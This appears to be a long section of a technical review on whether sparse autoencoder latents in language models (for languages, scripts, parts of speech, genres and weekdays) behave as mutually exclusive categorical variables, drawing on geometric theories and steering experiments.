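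Kim and colleagues wanted to stop the search system from favouring documents in the language of the query. For Chinese queries, the top 20 results contained on average 17.0 incorrect documents in Chinese and 0.4 in other languages. After they set the language latents to zero and rebuilt the vectors, the averages were 5.3 and 7.9. The average ranking score across ten query languages (nDCG@20, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.536 to 0.653. Rebuilding the vectors without zeroing any latents raised it only to 0.541, so the zeroed latents carried a good deal of language information. But the main experiments zeroed the unique and overlapping latents together, so these gains don't show that the information is in latents unique to one language.

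| Selection rule | What it counts | Firing it allows in other languages | Overlap between latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Mean value over tokens | No fixed limit | Not counted |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Share of tokens and of examples | In each, just under half of the highest rate | Counted for latents of the same language |
| Kim and colleagues | Share of texts | In each, just under 99.9% of texts | Not counted |

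None of these results shows that the latents for two languages exclude each other. The most selective ones, such as a Chinese latent and an Arabic one, probably overlap little on ordinary text. But this is an inference from their selectivity, and it is weakest for languages that resemble each other.

### Scripts

A latent that fires on Hindi text might respond to the Hindi language or to Devanagari, its usual script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated the two by using an automatic tool to convert text into the Latin alphabet while keeping the words and their order the same. They made one version with diacritics (marks such as the line over a long vowel) and one without. The sentences came from a parallel collection covering eleven languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese and Korean.

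They then ran SAE-LAPE separately on each version and measured the Jaccard similarity between the sets of latents it selected. In Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity between native and romanized text was typically below 0.3, and between romanized text and English it was close to zero. SAE-LAPE selected mostly different latents even for the two romanized versions of the same language. Similarity was higher for Spanish, which already uses the Latin alphabet and so changed little when romanized.

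Verma and colleagues conclude that script, more than language, determines which latents SAE-LAPE selects. The pattern also held in their larger models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which could translate romanized text reasonably well, so it does not come from a failure to understand that text. But the study compared sets of selected latents and did not measure how often native-script latents stay silent on romanized text. Because SAE-LAPE requires a latent to fire in 98% of sentences, one that fires in 99% of native-script Hindi sentences and 97% of romanized ones would be missing from the romanized set, although its behaviour hardly differs. The threshold is unlikely to explain the whole result, since individual neurons, selected by a different rule, also overlapped little.

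The version of SAE-LAPE in this study also uses a looser test for whether a latent belongs to a single language. It counts a latent as present in every language where its firing rate is at least 80% of its highest rate in any language, instead of 50%. A latent that fires on 50% of Spanish tokens and 39% of Portuguese tokens would count as Spanish only.

In a second experiment, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the script and vocabulary but destroys the syntax. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and those written in Cyrillic, the selected latents mostly stayed the same, with similarities often above 0.7. Several languages written in the Latin alphabet kept fewer of their latents. They take this to mean that some of these languages' latents depend on short sequences of words.

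If a language has its own script, a single token is usually enough to identify it. A Thai latent and a Korean latent that respond to letters will exclude each other because hardly any token contains both kinds, which is the same trivial reason that latents for two different words never overlap. French and Spanish share an alphabet and many tokens, so latents that separate them have to use other information, such as the surrounding words. Their mutual exclusion would be much better evidence that the model represents language as a variable, but latents selected for languages this similar are also the most likely to fire on each other's text.

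Because latents can depend on script, an exclusive group may also divide text more finely than by language. If one latent fires on Hindi in Devanagari and another on romanized Hindi, they could exclude each other perfectly even though the language is the same. The variable's values would then be combinations of language and script.

A minority of latents persisted after romanization, and these are better candidates for representing language itself. Verma and colleagues trained linear models to predict properties of a language, such as its family, syntax and sound system, from the firing of different sets of latents and neurons. The latents and neurons selected for both native and romanized text gave the best predictions.

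### Parts of speech

Parts of speech are a stricter test than languages, because the tagging scheme gives every word exactly one tag and the tag changes from word to word, so a latent cannot track it by responding to a passage's topic or alphabet. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) used an English text collection of about 252,000 tokens that linguists had annotated with 17 tags. The study applied a public TopK autoencoder with 131,072 latents to layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, near the output.

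For each part-of-speech tag, a classifier was trained to recognise words with that tag from the latents' values, and the latents were ranked by how much they counted in favour. Latents were then added to the tag's group from the top of the ranking until 95% of the words with that tag activated at least one of them. The groups range from about 4 latents for coordinating conjunctions such as "and" to about 80 for adjectives. Together they contain 498 different latents, of which 12% belong to more than one group. A classifier that used only these 498 latents chose the right tag roughly 87% of the time, about as often as one that used all the latents.

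This rule is designed for completeness, not exclusion. It ensures that nearly every noun activates at least one latent in the noun group. It discourages latents that fire on other words, but only indirectly, through the classifier, and it doesn't test whether the groups for two tags fire on the same word.

The co-activation matrix comes close to such a check. On text that they had held back, Bondielli and colleagues calculated

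M(c, g) = share of words with tag c on which at least one latent in the group for tag g fires

If the groups matched the tags perfectly, M would be 1 when c and g are the same tag and 0 otherwise. To summarise each row, they divided a tag's own entry by the sum of the row:

D(c) = M(c, c) / (M(c, NOUN) + M(c, VERB) + … )

They describe D = 1 as meaning that a group fires only on words with its own tag. As written, however, the formula adds up different groups on the same words, so D = 1 means that no other group fires on words with tag c. This makes it more useful for studying exclusion. The sum of the row is the average number of groups that fire on a word with tag c, and dividing M(c, c) by D(c) recovers it:

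| Tag | Own group fires on | D | Average number of groups firing, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 97.7% of words | 0.350 | 2.8 |
| Noun | 94.9% | 0.336 | 2.8 |
| Verb | 95.2% | 0.303 | 3.1 |
| Pronoun | 97.0% | 0.225 | 4.3 |
| Interjection | 92.4% | 0.093 | 9.9 |

The last column could not exceed 1 if at most one group fired on any word, but nearly two groups besides the noun group fire on the average noun. The mean of D over all tags is 0.27, well above the 0.06 that would result if every group fired equally often, so groups do tend to fire more on their own tags. The mean is 0.15 at layer 2 and 0.32 at layer 15. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that tags and groups of latents correspond one to one only to a limited extent.

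The matrix probably overstates the overlap between individual latents. Twelve percent of the latents belong to two groups and make both fire. A group also counts as firing if any one of its members does, so a group of 80 latents is more likely to fire on the wrong words than a group of 4. The matrix only rules out exclusion between the groups as selected, so there could still be a noun latent and a verb latent that never overlap.

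Some of the overlap has a linguistic explanation. The verb and noun groups both fire on words such as "drink", which can be either. The groups for subordinating conjunctions and prepositions share words like "after" and "since". Adjective latents often fire on nouns, perhaps because English puts adjectives next to the nouns they modify. These latents seem to respond to a word's form and neighbours as well as its grammatical role.

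Bondielli and colleagues also found a confound in a small set of artificial sentences such as "I see the dog". Several latents fired on "I" and looked like pronoun latents, but when the researchers put "1." in front of the sentence, these latents fired on the "1" instead. They were responding to the first token of the text, whatever its part of speech. In these sentences, the groups of latents identified 94% of the correct part-of-speech tags, but only 19% of the tags they indicated were right.

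A latent that fires on the first token of a text can distort measurements of exclusion in both directions. It overlaps with latents for whichever part of speech opens the text, which adds overlap between groups that would otherwise be separate. But it would rarely fire together with a latent for commas, since text seldom starts with a comma, and this exclusion reflects token position rather than part of speech.

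The smallest groups may consist of latents for individual words. There are few determiners, so a handful of latents can cover them, and a latent for "the" and a latent for "a" would account for most occurrences. Bondielli and colleagues therefore treat the size of a group as a measure of how varied its words are, not as evidence of an abstract category. To test how well the classifier could do by memorising words, they gave every word a random tag and trained it again. It reached 54% accuracy, against 88% with the real tags. Memorisation does not explain the whole result, but it explains enough that exclusion between, say, the determiner and conjunction groups would be weak evidence of a grammatical variable.

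### Genres and domains

The best-known result on kinds of text comes from Li and colleagues, who counted overlap in blocks of 256 tokens, as described in the previous section. They used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, an average of 41 of which fire on each token. From the counts they calculated phi for every pair of latents, then applied spectral clustering, which puts similar items in the same group. They called the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain.

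With two lobes, one contained latents that fire mainly on code and mathematics, and the other those that fire mainly on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary debates, and one for scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with every measure of co-firing tested. Latents in the same lobe also tended to have similar decoder directions, and a simple classifier could predict a latent's lobe from its direction far better than from random vectors.

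Li and colleagues counted co-firing to find latents that fire together. Latents in different lobes co-fire less than latents in the same lobe, but they may still fire together. To label the lobes, the study ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded, for each 256-token block, the lobe with the highest proportion of its latents firing. This rule picks exactly one lobe per block, so the result looks like a categorical variable even if latents from several lobes fire. At 41 firings per token, a block contains about 10,000 firings, which would rarely all come from one lobe.

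More recently, Andrylie and colleagues found two individual English latents in layer 15 of Llama 3.2 1B that seem to separate by genre. The strongest examples for one were conversational, with filler words and hesitations, while those for the other were formal or factual. Despite these descriptions, the two latents may not exclude each other across sentences. Both appear among the language-specific latents, and if they passed the SAE-LAPE thresholds, each fires in at least 98% of the English examples in the sample, so both fire in at least 96%. They could still be mutually exclusive on individual tokens.

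The descriptions are misleading here because a language model wrote them from each latent's strongest activations. When Andrylie and colleagues tested such descriptions, latents usually fired where their descriptions predicted (precision 0.85), but the descriptions missed about a third of the places where latents fired (recall 0.64). Unexpected overlap is most likely among weak activations, so two latents with incompatible descriptions may fire together quite often.

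### Mixed and borderline text

A French latent and a Spanish latent are unlikely to fire together in text that is entirely in one language. They could both fire in text that mixes French and Spanish, so such text can show whether they behave as alternatives or simply respond to different words.

Deng and colleagues tested code-switching, which is changing language within a text. They had GPT-4o write five sentences in each language that end in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean value of the Spanish latents on a French or Korean noun was higher after a Spanish sentence than on the noun alone, but lower than on a Spanish noun. The Spanish context also lowered the French latents on French nouns and the Korean latents on Korean nouns. Both changes were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

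We would expect this pattern if the latents represented competing hypotheses about the text's language. It isn't consistent with latents that respond only to particular words, because the noun did not change. The smaller effect on Korean nouns fits the findings about script, since a word in the Korean alphabet is recognisably Korean in any context.

The trade-off is partial, however. On a French noun after Spanish words, the Spanish latents have an intermediate average activation, and the French latents' average falls, but not necessarily to zero. If both fire on the same noun, they are not exclusive on code-switched text. The averages don't show whether this happens, because they would be the same if the Spanish latents fired on some nouns and the French latents on others. Five sentences per language are also too few to establish exclusion, although a single noun on which both fire would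 disprove it.

Closely related languages cause latents to overlap even when a text doesn't mix languages. Andrylie and colleagues identified 503 latents that their thresholds assign to two or more languages. The Romance languages shared many of these with one another, as did Russian and Bulgarian, and English most closely matched German. A latent that fires on both French and Spanish would often fire together with a latent specific to French, so a group containing both is not exclusive, even if the French-specific and Spanish-specific latents never overlap. The groupings also match scripts, since the Romance languages all use the Latin alphabet and Russian and Bulgarian both use Cyrillic. Comparing Hindi and Urdu would separate the effects of relatedness and script, because the two languages are closely related but use different scripts.

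Loanwords may explain some of the latent sharing between less closely related languages. English shares a moderate number of latents with the Romance languages, which Andrylie and colleagues suggest reflects the Latin influence on English vocabulary. They offer a similar explanation for the latents shared by Chinese, Japanese and Korean, since Japanese and Korean borrowed many words from Chinese. Both explanations are conjectures. A more direct test would be to measure latent activations on a word such as "weekend" in a French sentence. Based on the code-switching results, the French context should raise the French latent's activation on this word and lower the English one's. If the French latent did not activate on "weekend", it would be responding to vocabulary rather than context.

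Code with English comments is hard to assign to one of the lobes of Li and colleagues. A comment is English prose inside a program, so a 256-token block from a well-documented program is likely to activate many latents from both the code lobe and the prose lobe. Assigning the block to a single lobe hides this overlap. The deeper difficulty is that human language and kind of document seem to vary separately. When Andrylie and colleagues artificially strengthened the latents for another language, the model could write programs with comments in that language and keywords in English. A French latent and a latent for program files should therefore fire together on a French comment. If a search over English prose and uncommented code returned an English latent and a code latent as an exclusive pair, the exclusion would come from the choice of text.

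## When a group of latents stands for a categorical variable

Suppose a search turns up an exclusive group with one latent each for French, German and Thai. A researcher could draw any of three conclusions from it, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | What it says about language | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive text | A passage is normally in one language at a time | The latents fire on different tokens |
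| Shared geometry | The network stores the languages as a related set of directions | The directions are arranged in a way that unrelated directions are not |
| Displacement | Later layers treat the languages as alternatives, so strengthening one weakens the others | Someone changes the activations and the later layers respond this way |

Exclusive firing is good evidence for exclusive text, but it provides almost no evidence about the other two claims. Two imaginary networks show why. Network 1 has a French direction and a German direction, and a later layer reads each one separately, so a stronger French signal raises the scores of French words and a stronger German signal raises the scores of German words. Network 2 has the same two directions, but its later layer compares them and passes on only the larger. On single-language text the two networks behave identically, and an autoencoder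 trained on either would learn the same two exclusive latents. They differ only when someone sets both directions high by hand. Network 1 then favours both French and German words, while Network 2 favours words from only one language.

Mutually exclusive latents may have no shared geometry. Three latents for "dog", "sandwich" and "running" would never fire on the same token, but there is no reason to expect their directions to have any particular arrangement. Conversely, GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle but fails at simple questions that Mistral 7B answers using such a circle, as discussed below.

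### Categories as simplices

The most developed proposal about shared geometry comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. It concerns the last step of a language model, where the model turns its final activation vector into probabilities for the next token:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the final vector for the text x, and γ(y) is a fixed vector for each token y in the vocabulary, called its unembedding vector. Park and colleagues first rescale the space:

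g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

This whitening transformation rescales the space so that the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction. A compensating change to λ(x) keeps the model's probabilities the same.

An attribute, such as "mammal", corresponds to the set of tokens that have it ("dog", "cats", "Tiger" and so on). One attribute is subordinate to another if its set of tokens lies inside the other's, as "mammal" is to "animal". Adding the direction for "animal" to the final vector must make an animal word more likely without changing the probabilities of anything else that the model can vary freely, such as the output language. It must also not affect subordinate choices, such as the choice between a mammal and a bird, because otherwise the direction would be a mix of "animal" and "mammal".

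These conditions imply that every animal word has the same dot product with the animal direction, since any difference between "dog" and "cat" would make one more likely relative to the other as the direction is added. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero. If the direction has length one, the animal words' shared dot product b is a natural length for the vector representing "animal". "Animal" is then a point in the space as well as a direction, so we can ask what shape several such points form.

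The result for hierarchies is that the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent. The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part of its own. The result for categories is that the vectors for k mutually exclusive attributes, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form a simplex if, for every way of dividing probability among the attributes, some context leads the model to that division. A simplex is a triangle for three attributes, a tetrahedron for four, and in general k points of which none lies in the line, plane or flat space through the others.

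Exclusivity is an assumption of this theorem, and the condition about dividing probability freely does most of the work. Imagine four values with one word each, whose unembedding vectors sit at the corners A, B, C and D of a square. Opposite corners of a square have the same sum, A + C = B + D, so in any context the scores of A and C add up to the same total as the scores of B and D. It follows that

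P(A) P(C) = P(B) P(D)

The model could make any one of the four words likely, but it could never give A and C half the probability each and leave almost nothing for B and D. A tetrahedral arrangement would allow this.

Park and colleagues tested the account on Gemma 2B, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy of meanings. They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each concept, they estimated a vector from 80% of its words by looking for a direction along which those words have similar, large values, then projected the other 20% onto that vector. If the theory holds, the projection divided by the vector's length should be about 1, and it was. The steps from parent to child were also close to perpendicular to the steps from grandparent to parent.

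The evidence for simplices is thinner, consisting of three-dimensional plots of a few animal categories, made from word lists that ChatGPT-4 produced and the researchers checked. In the plots, mammal, bird and fish form a triangle perpendicular to the "animal" vector, and adding reptile gives a tetrahedron.

### Random categories also form simplices

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis on five nonsense categories that should not have this structure, each a list of around a hundred unrelated objects. The nonsense categories also formed simplices, as did the animal categories when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones.

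Simplices are hard to avoid in a space with many dimensions. Four points chosen at random in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions will practically never lie in one plane, so they form a tetrahedron whatever they stand for. Random directions in that space are also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically only about 0.02 in size. Whitening brings vectors even closer to perpendicular. Among the emotion words that the critics tested, joy was perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

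They also give a small example with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are exactly perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and the others "rubes", and make "lant" a kind of blegg with a as its only token. These categories are inventions, but they satisfy the theorem about hierarchies. The critique writes the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c, for which the relation fails. With the length that Park and colleagues prescribe, the vector is (a + b + c)/3, and then

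blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

So the objection holds once the lengths are right. The fact that a set of vectors forms a simplex is not evidence that the network represents a category.

Park replied to this kind of objection in an online comment. "Dog" is on the word lists for both "mammal" and "animal", so the two estimated vectors share data, and that overlap alone could create the right angles. When the researchers split the words so that the vectors no longer shared data, shuffled unembedding vectors stopped producing right angles, but the real ones still did. This is a reasonable answer for hierarchies. For simplices, Park says the contribution is to give concepts vectors with a length, which leads to shapes, and adds that the words of each category should in theory cluster at the corners.

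Clustering of held-out words is a better test than the shape of the figure. The words in a random list of objects share little that could carry over from 80% of them to the other 20%, so held-out projections near 1 are less likely than a tetrahedron to arise by chance. The claims about shape have also become more modest. The abstract of the 2024 version called simple categorical concepts simplices, while the abstract of the conference version (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) calls them polytopes. A polytope here is the solid figure whose corners are the values, and the 2024 version already noted that even {dog, sandwich, running} has one.

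One follow-up, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), points out that the method handles only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it can't express that Babe Ruth is a baseball player. The method also covers only the unembedding layer, so the study examines the intermediate layers, where researchers usually train autoencoders. A second follow-up, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), argues that hierarchical geometry comes from how often words appear near one another. In word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from such statistics, the main directions of variation separate the branches of a taxonomy from coarse to fine. Language models show the same pattern, but without exact right angles. If word2vec has this geometry, the geometry can't be evidence of displacement, because word2vec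 has no later layers in which one value could displace another.

### What a related set of latents would look like

The hierarchical result suggests something to look for in a dictionary of latents. Suppose that four latents stand for the values of one variable, and that each decoder direction combines a shared part, such as "animal", with a part of its own. Let the two parts be perpendicular and equally long, and let the four individual parts point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, so that the cosine between any two of them is −1/3. The cosine between two whole decoder directions is then

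(1 − 1/3) / (1 + 1) = 1/3

The latents would have clearly similar directions but never fire together. This is unusual because latents with similar directions more often fire together, as Li and colleagues found for their lobes.

Any four perpendicular directions of equal length form a tetrahedron, with pairwise cosines of −1/3, once their average is subtracted. Finding a tetrahedron this way therefore doesn't show that the four latents are related. This is the simplex problem on a smaller scale. The informative part is what the directions share, which the subtraction removes.

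Park and colleagues point out that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" are nearly collinear, which may make them hard for an autoencoder to separate. They suggest a dictionary with one entry for "animal" and others for the differences, such as mammal minus animal. Training an autoencoder for reconstruction and sparsity does not particularly favor that division.

### Features that cannot be split

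Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, start from a different question. They ask when several dimensions of the activation space have to count as one feature instead of several. Their definition treats a feature as a function that assigns a point in a space of one or more dimensions to each input where the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of that space splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

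- The parts are statistically independent, p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), as latitude and longitude might be for place names.
- The distribution is a mixture, meaning that it consists of two separate pieces, on one of which b is always zero.

If no rotation and shift does this, the feature is irreducible.

Under the mixture condition, features that never co-occur count as separate features that share a space. Engels and colleagues give the example of dog breed stored as a "one-hot" code, in which each breed has its own axis and exactly one axis is nonzero. This is the textbook form of a categorical variable, but their definition splits it into one feature per breed. Mutual exclusion therefore counts against treating a group as a single object.

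This is compatible with the simplex account, even though a one-hot code puts the breeds at the corners of a simplex. The simplex account is about where the values sit, while this one is about whether describing the values one at a time loses anything. For exclusive values at perpendicular corners, it loses nothing. A group of latents is more than a list only if its values have some further relation, such as an order.

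Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define graded versions. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fit into a thin band around some flat slice through the space. The half-width of the band is a small fraction ε of the points' typical distance from the slice, and Engels and colleagues use ε = 0.1.

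The graded mixture index separates a one-hot code for the days of the week from a circular one. Suppose that the seven days are equally common and each is represented by a single point. In a one-hot code, six of the seven days have a value of zero on Monday's axis, so the index is 6/7, or 86%. If the days are instead evenly spaced around a circle, a straight line can pass through at most two of them, so the index is 2/7, or 29%. Under the strict definition, taken literally, both codes would count as mixtures, because even on the circle a line through two points misses the other five.

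### The circle of weekdays

To find irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and viewed them along their main directions of variation. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle, in order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the weekday group ranked 9th for irreducibility, the years 15th and the months 28th.

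The circle takes two dimensions, so two latents could in principle reconstruct it, but both would have to fire for most days, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An autoencoder can lower the penalty by using many latents that each cover part of the circle. Latents for different days might then almost never fire together, and a researcher counting co-occurrences would find what looks like a categorical variable with seven values. Treating the days as interchangeable categories would miss their arrangement in the network's representation, where Tuesday is next to Monday and far from Friday.

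The values are not strictly discrete. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the activations onto the plane that represents the weekdays. The early phrase lay towards Sunday and the late one towards Tuesday. Text names one day at a time, so they could not have found this by counting exclusive firings.

A circle also limits what a later layer can read from it. Suppose the layer scores each day by the dot product of that day's position with some point in the plane. Monday and Thursday score equally only if that point lies halfway between them around the circle, or directly opposite the halfway point. With the halfway point, Tuesday and Wednesday score about four times as high as Monday and Thursday. So the layer could not favour Monday and Thursday equally while ruling out the days between them, as the simplex theorem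 assumes a layer can. Other directions in the activation space may make this possible, and the theorem covers only the final layer.

### Does the model use the circle?

The second half of the study tests whether models compute with the circles. The prompts ask, for example, what day is two days from Monday, and cover all 49 combinations of a day and a number from one to seven, plus the 144 equivalent combinations for months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, although its autoencoders contain clear circles. In GPT-2, then, the days are mutually exclusive in text and lie on a shared circle, but this task gives no evidence that later layers use that arrangement.

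Engels and colleagues changed the day in the activations of the two models that could do the task. They fitted a linear map from the activations to a circle and replaced the position on the circle with that of another day. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, because the activation may also encode the day elsewhere. As comparisons, they replaced the whole layer, replaced only its five main directions of variation, and set the layer to its average.

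The researchers measured the effect as the score of the original answer minus the score of the answer that would be right for the new day, so a more negative number means a larger shift towards the new answer. In early layers, changing the circle alone had almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer, and it usually did better than replacing the five main directions. In Mistral 7B, changing the plane found by the autoencoder also worked. At layer 8, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted circle. When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, but the fitted circle gave only 0.03.

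These experiments show that later layers read the day from the circle. They support displacement only in a limited sense, because the researchers removed the old day themselves by overwriting its position. But a point in a plane has only one angle, so a layer that reads the day from the angle cannot read two days at once. Any displacement here would come from the geometry and would need no separate mechanism to suppress the other days.

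### Steering the output language

Language is the variable with the most direct evidence on displacement. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, changed the output language of Gemma 2 models by adjusting a single latent. They compared the average values of latents on 1,000 English sentences with those on translations into Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French. At each layer they took the three latents with the largest differences. Then they gave the model an English prompt, added the average difference to one latent's value, and passed the decoded change on to the rest of the network:

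h′ = h + g(z′) − g(z)

Here h is the activation vector, z and z′ are the latent values before and after the change, and g is the decoder. Because only the difference between the two reconstructions is added to h, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct does not change.

The researchers used 500 English prompts, let the model write up to 50 tokens, and identified the language of the result with fastText. To measure meaning, they compared the output with the English prompt using LaBSE, a model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings in different languages. For Gemma 2 9B the results were:

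| Target language | Output in target language, one latent steered | Output in target language, model asked in the prompt | Similarity of meaning, steered | Similarity of meaning, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The comparison model was the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with "Please generate in" and the language's name before the prompt. Two English continuations of the same prompt had a similarity of 0.46, so steering seems to have kept the topic about as well as rerunning the model does.

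These success rates are probably somewhat optimistic, since Chou and colleagues report the best of the three latents. The comparison with prompting shows whether steering is a good way to change the language. To test displacement, a more useful control would change a latent unrelated to language by the same amount, to show how often a disturbance of that size changes the language anyway. Random disturbances seldom produce fluent Chinese, so this control probably wouldn't overturn the result, but it would show how much of the effect is due to the chosen latent.

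The study also found tentative evidence that the language latents share a mechanism. At layer 29 of Gemma 2 9B, one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) contributed far more than any other to the language latents in all four languages. It contributed strongly to the Chinese latent on Chinese text and to the French latent on French text, but not to one language's latent on another language's text. One would expect this if the network handled language as one variable, with a single component writing whichever value fits the input. The measurement used 50 sentences per language, and the researchers acknowledge that it is correlational.

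### A language signal that latents fail to reproduce

Qian and Scherrer (2026) found a much less favourable result for latents in *Language Defaults Before Content*. Their translation prompts ended with the name of the target language and a colon, and they chose sentences that a model translates well in one direction but badly in another. One layer at a time, they replaced the activation vector at the last token of the failing prompt with a vector from a successful prompt. Their main model was Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers.

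A replacement vector could carry the content of the sentence, the intended language or both, so they compared four kinds:

- **Matched:** the vector from the successful translation of the same sentence.
- **Shuffled:** the vector from the successful translation of a different sentence.
- **Mean:** the average over all the successful translations.
- **Mean difference:** the average successful vector minus the average failing one, which they added to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

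When the successful translation direction was into English, all four vectors had the same effect at the same depth. The researchers scored each output by its overlap with the correct English translation. From layer 15 to layer 16, the gain rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matched vector and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled vector. Since a vector from the wrong sentence worked just as well, the vectors at this layer must carry a general signal for English. The mean difference also worked, so one fixed direction was enough, and the model kept its own representation of the sentence.

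Content arrived one layer later. On a multiple-choice reading test, the matched vector raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while the shuffled vector stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Other languages came later still. When the new target was not English, the switch mostly happened around layers 22 to 24, and it was far from reliable:

| The two possible target languages | Largest share of outputs that switched |
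|---|---|
| Khmer and Chinese | 44% |
| Khmer and Hindi | 42% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) and Swedish | 12% |
| Ukrainian and Russian | 8% |

In Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, English also appeared first, then content, then the specific language, although the steps were more gradual in Llama. English seems to be a default that appears early, and the network determines which other language to use several layers later. If this is right, the languages are not equivalent values of one variable in these models. A group with one latent per language at a single layer could miss this structure, because the layer that best separates English from the rest may differ from the one that best separates Ukrainian from Russian.

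Qian and Scherrer then tried to produce the switch to English with sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma Scope 2. They ranked latents by how well they distinguished the two conditions and checked by hand that the top ones related to the right languages. This left 3 to 7 latents per layer. They turned off the latents for the original language, turned on the latents for the new one, or did both. Replacing the whole vector, or adding the mean difference, put 76% to 97% of outputs into English. Changing the latents left the share at 0% to 5%, the same as with no intervention. Using as many as 100 latents, a dictionary of a different width, or four times the strength made no difference.

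The failure seems to come from how the dictionary covers this particular direction. Poor reconstruction doesn't fully explain it, because the autoencoders reconstructed 90% to 96% of the activation vector by length. The decoder directions of the 50 top-ranked latents accounted for 80% of the difference between the two conditions at layer 13, but only 48% and 54% at layers 15 and 16, where the switch to English happens.

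For close relatives such as Ukrainian and Russian, by contrast, the top 50 latents accounted for 91% to 95% of the difference at layers 24 and 25, so the dictionary captured the distinction well. Yet changing those latents did not change the output language, and replacing the entire vector switched it in only 6% or 7% of outputs. A pair of latents could therefore distinguish Ukrainian from Russian cleanly, and even exclude each other, at a position where neither measurably affects the output language.

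The results on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are less contradictory than they look. The steering experiment started from English prompts with no stated target language and worked best in the middle and late layers (layers 29 to 36 of 42 for Spanish and French). The translation experiment went the other way, into English, and edited only one vector, at the end of a prompt that stated the original target language, so earlier positions still carried that instruction. Qian and Scherrer stress that a negative result at one position does not show that the model lacks a signal, since other tokens may carry it.

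### Turning on two values at once

The clearest test of displacement would be to raise the latents for two languages together and see what the model does, as with the two imaginary networks. None of these studies did this deliberately, but each came close.

Chou and colleagues raised the target-language latent and left all the others alone, so any English latents that were firing on the English prompt kept firing at that layer. The model still wrote mostly in the new language, though one Spanish continuation and one French one begin with an English "for" before switching. This is closer to the new language replacing English than to an even blend. However, a model writes one token after another, and most tokens after a Spanish word will be Spanish whatever is happening inside the model. FastText also assigns a single language to the whole output, which hides small amounts of mixing. To establish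 displacement inside the network, the researchers would have had to check whether English latents in later layers stopped firing, and they did not measure this.

In a code-switching experiment by Deng and colleagues, a Spanish context lowered the activations of French latents on French nouns, as displacement predicts. This supplies part of the missing evidence.

Qian and Scherrer also tried adding the new language's latents without removing the old ones, and the output language did not change. It also stayed the same when they removed the old latents as well, so the first result is not evidence that the old language resists being displaced. The chosen latents had too little influence at that position for the experiment to reveal any competition between them.

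The effect of turning on two weekdays at once depends on how the days are arranged. On a circle, the positions of Monday and Wednesday add up to a point exactly in Tuesday's direction, about 1.25 times as far from the centre. Engels and colleagues did not add two days, but they did set the activation to a grid of points across the plane, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. Mistral 7B's preferred answer depended mainly on the angle, so Monday and Wednesday together should act like Tuesday. If the values were instead at the corners of a simplex, no mixture of two would coincide with a third, and a later layer could in principle detect both.

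## Why training favours latents that do not fire together

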